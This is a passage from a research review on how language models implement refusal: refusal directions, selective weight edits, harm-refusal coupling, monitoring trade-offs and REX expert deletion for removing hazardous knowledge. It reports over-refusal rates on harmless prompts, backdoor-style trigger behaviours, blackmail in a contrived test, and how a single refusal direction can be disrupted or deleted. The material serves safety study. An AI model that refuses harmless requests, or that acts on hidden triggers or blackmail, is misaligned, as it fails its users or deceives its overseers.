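Nguyen and colleagues also compared three ways of training the same base models to refuse: ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning on replies that reason about the request before deciding, and ORPO, a form of preference optimisation. Each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In all three base models, the directions from ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO were closer to each other than either was to the direction from training with reasoning. In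 Qwen3, ordinary fine-tuning and ORPO also produced a difference between harmful and harmless prompts that peaked in the middle layers and then shrank, while the difference grew gradually through the network when the model was trained with reasoning.

The components that most affected refusal also depended on the training method and the model. When Nguyen and colleagues patched activations in Llama, the largest effect after ordinary fine-tuning came from an attention head that worked against refusal. After training with reasoning, the largest effect came from a late feed-forward network that promoted refusal, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several feed-forward networks. In Qwen3, feed-forward networks had the largest effects under all three methods.

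The researchers attribute these differences to the training objective rather than the data, but they did not fully separate the two. ORPO needs a preferred and a rejected reply for every prompt, so its training set had 11,179 prompts instead of 20,000. Training with reasoning also changes what the model writes first. After ordinary fine-tuning, the activations at the end of a harmful prompt must set up a refusal. After training with reasoning, they only need to set up the first words of an analysis, and whether the model refuses can be determined later. A weaker or differently oriented signal at the end of the prompt could therefore mean only that refusal has not yet been determined at that point.

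Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. The fine-tuned models had learned hidden behaviours that respond to a trigger, broad misbehaviour from narrow training, or traits passed on through seemingly unrelated data. The finding may not carry over to ordinary safety training, because none of these is refusal and narrow training of this kind can leave unusually strong traces.

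If it does carry over, it would help reconcile the results. A base model could have a neuron that promotes apologetic wording in customer-service letters, and safety training would then only need to make it active on harmful requests as well. Herring and colleagues found that clamping neurons barely changed refusal in base models, and concluded that alignment training forms the refusal mechanism. But the base models may have already had the neurons and lacked only their connection to harmful requests. Even so, a mechanism built from such neurons would fail the second condition for a module, because the apology neuron would still be needed for letters.

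Even when a behaviour clearly comes from fine-tuning, researchers may not be able to trace it to particular examples. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied undesirable traits, including confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived scenario, in a version of Google's Gemini that had only supervised fine-tuning. For both of these traits, they found small sets of training prompts where replacing the replies with a different model's removed the trait, but dropping the prompts did not. If refusal is similar, it may be no easier to isolate in the training data than in the weights.

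### Adding refusal for one category at a time

Developers can make refusal more like a separate module even if it is not one by default. In *C-∆⊖ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tried to add refusals for one category of request without affecting harmless requests. They first estimated which channels in the feed-forward networks contribute most to the difference between refusing and complying. They then trained one copy of the model to refuse requests in the category and another to comply with them, changing only the weights attached to those channels. Adding the difference between the two copies' weights to the original model makes it refuse more. The edit typically changes less than 5% of the weights.

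The researchers tested six Llama and Gemma models on five categories. The table shows average results across the six models for the restricted edit and for a similar edit that could change any weight.

| Category | Harmful prompts refused: before | Restricted edit | Unrestricted edit | Harmless prompts refused: restricted edit | Unrestricted edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 35% | 84% | 83% | 4% | 18% |
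| Hate speech | 57% | 83% | 83% | 2% | 11% |
| Health advice | 12% | 49% | 58% | 6% | 18% |
| Legal advice | 3% | 33% | 36% | 5% | 9% |
| Sexual content | 9% | 63% | 58% | 4% | 14% |

Before editing, the models refused about 1% of the harmless prompts. The two edits added similar numbers of refusals on harmful prompts, but the restricted one caused far fewer refusals on harmless prompts. Steering every prompt towards refusal did much worse than either edit, making the models refuse 43% of the harmless prompts on average.

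This is good evidence that an edit can add refusals fairly selectively, but it tells us less about where refusal normally happens. Changing fewer weights may limit side effects whichever weights they are, so the relevant comparison is with a random selection of the same size. The method also picks the same fraction of channels in every layer, so it would spread the edit through the network even if refusal depended on only a few layers. Finally, if refusal of crime were a separate module, adding it should leave refusals of hate speech unchanged. The harmless prompts in the table can't test this because they test only for unwanted refusals.

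The models hardly ever refused requests for legal advice before the edit, and they still answered about two thirds of them afterwards. Strengthening an existing refusal seems easier than creating one, as we would expect if the edit connects new requests to a mechanism that other refusals already use.

### Coupling harm to refusal

Other developers try to make refusal more reliable by tying it more closely to the rest of the model. *HARC* describes a fine-tuning method for this, motivated by the finding that a model can detect harm without refusing. The method couples the harm direction with the refusal direction, so that a signal along one comes with a signal along the other. The training covers the tokens of the reply as well as those of the prompt, because models often detect harm in what they are writing even when they did not detect it in the request. This gives the model another chance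 to refuse after it has started to reply.

The researchers report that the method balanced safety, general ability and over-refusal better than six alternatives. They attribute the lack of side effects to the training, which targets only the subspace spanned by the two directions and leaves the rest of the residual stream alone. That explanation is incomplete because a change along one direction can affect others in later layers, as happened with the orthogonal refusal directions. The measured abilities are better evidence that such effects do little damage.

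If harm recognition and refusal are only loosely linked, a model may still answer a harmless question that it mistakes for a harmful one. Coupling them more tightly would, in principle, turn more of these mistakes into refusals. *HARC* reports no increase in over-refusal, so its models presumably recognised harm accurately enough on the test prompts. Whether over-refusal increases on other prompts would depend on how accurately the models recognise harm in them.

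### Spreading the refusal signal

A single direction that controls most refusals is also a single point of failure. Labunets traces this concentration to repeated openings, and the mathematics shows how much variety would be needed to avoid it. When training raises the probability of a token *r* as the first word of a reply, it pushes the last layer's activation along

*w*ᵣ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ*w*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the vector that the network uses to score token *j*, and *p*ⱼ is the probability it currently gives that token. If every refusal begins with "I", every harmful prompt contributes the same first term, so the pushes largely agree.

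For the training targets alone, the stable rank (Labunets's measure of spread) equals one divided by the share of refusals that have the most common opening. If all 40 refusals begin with "I", it is 1. If four openings are used ten times each, it is 4. If 36 refusals begin with "I" and the other four each begin differently, it is 40/36, or about 1.1, even though there are five openings. A few unusual refusals therefore raise the stable rank very little, and a larger increase requires the most common opening to become less common. The network's own predictions and its later layers alter these numbers, so the formula describes a tendency rather than the final geometry.

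Developers can also try to make refusal depend on many tokens of the reply instead of the first few. For this purpose, Abu Shairah and colleagues (2025) built Extended Refusal, a dataset in which the replies discuss the request and explain the objection before declining. The reasoning examples that Nguyen and colleagues used have a similar structure, and in Gemma they also reduced over-refusal. After training with reasoning, the model refused only 0.8% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 36.0% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.6% after ORPO. It also gave fewer harmful answers than the ordinarily fine-tuned model. ORPO reduced harmful answers further, to zero on one test set, so the model trained with reasoning over-refused less than the ORPO model but was somewhat less safe.

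### Easier to inspect, easier to lose

If refusal depends mainly on one direction, a developer can monitor it by computing one projection per token, and can check that direction first when a model refuses a harmless question. A detector like Latent Guard relies on the harm signal being similarly simple. But an edit, later training or an unusual prompt that disturbs that direction can remove most refusals at once. Spreading the signal over more directions makes refusal harder to disrupt, but also harder to find, explain and correct.

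Nguyen and colleagues looked for a training method that avoids this trade-off. They wanted refusal that does not depend on a few components, safety that does not reduce general ability, and behaviour that developers can correct with small edits. None of their three methods achieved all of these. ORPO was the best at preventing harmful answers, but its mechanism was too spread out for developers to correct by adjusting a small part.

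The steering results depend heavily on the model. Steering Gemma towards refusal changed its accuracy on 200 MMLU questions by only a few points. Steering Llama cut its accuracy from 35.5% to zero in the version trained with ordinary fine-tuning, and from 28.5% to zero in the version trained with ORPO. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero means that Llama had stopped giving usable answers, either because the steering damaged it or because it was refusing the questions. If it was refusing, the score is little evidence of lost knowledge and shows only that steering caused over-refusal, which also happens in other models when the steering is strong enough.

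The trade-off may not be as strict as these three methods suggest. Training with varied openings raises the number of directions, but a developer who knows all of them could still monitor each one. Monitoring is harder when the contributions are small, interact, or appear only after something else has failed. Nguyen and colleagues trained models of eight or nine billion parameters on modest amounts of data, and larger models trained for longer may behave differently.

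### Removing knowledge instead of protecting refusal

Refusal controls whether a model uses dangerous knowledge in a reply, but it leaves the knowledge in place. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, a method designed to make the knowledge itself removable. REX adds new experts to a mixture-of-experts model, moves hazardous knowledge about biology or cybersecurity into them, and deletes them before public release. The developer can keep the complete version for authorised researchers.

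To choose a starting point, Jin and colleagues count how often the router selects each existing expert on hazardous and on general text. The experts with the largest differences become templates for the new ones. Researchers use much the same statistic to find safety experts, but this method does not require those experts to have had a special role from the beginning. Jin and colleagues weaken the original experts rather than setting them to zero, which they say would severely damage general ability. This suggests that the experts most associated with hazardous text were not separate modules.

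Training then separates the hazardous knowledge from the rest. Hazardous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the original ones and cannot use the new ones. Two penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts and keep general tokens away from them. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in parts that this training leaves unchanged, so after deleting the new experts, the team applies a light version of an existing unlearning method, which trains a model to forget.

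In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, deleting the experts lowered accuracy on the biology questions in WMDP by 48.4 percentage points and changed MMLU accuracy by less than three points. The removal also lasted through further fine-tuning on 250 million tokens. The REX model's score on those biology questions rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score for the strongest of the other unlearning methods rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%. That rebound fits Shone and Dunlap's finding in cybersecurity that most of the unlearning methods they tested seemed to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

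REX shows that developers can build something close to a module into a model that did not have one, but it does not show that refusal is a module. Developers want hazardous knowledge to be easy to delete and hard to restore. But if refusal sat in a few removable experts, anyone with the weights could delete those experts and keep the hazardous knowledge.

Removing specialised knowledge from a model can make safety depend less on refusal, because the model is less dangerous when its refusals fail. But this works only for harmful requests that need such knowledge. Writing a phishing email takes little more than the ability to write a convincing letter from a bank, and a developer cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at writing ordinary letters.
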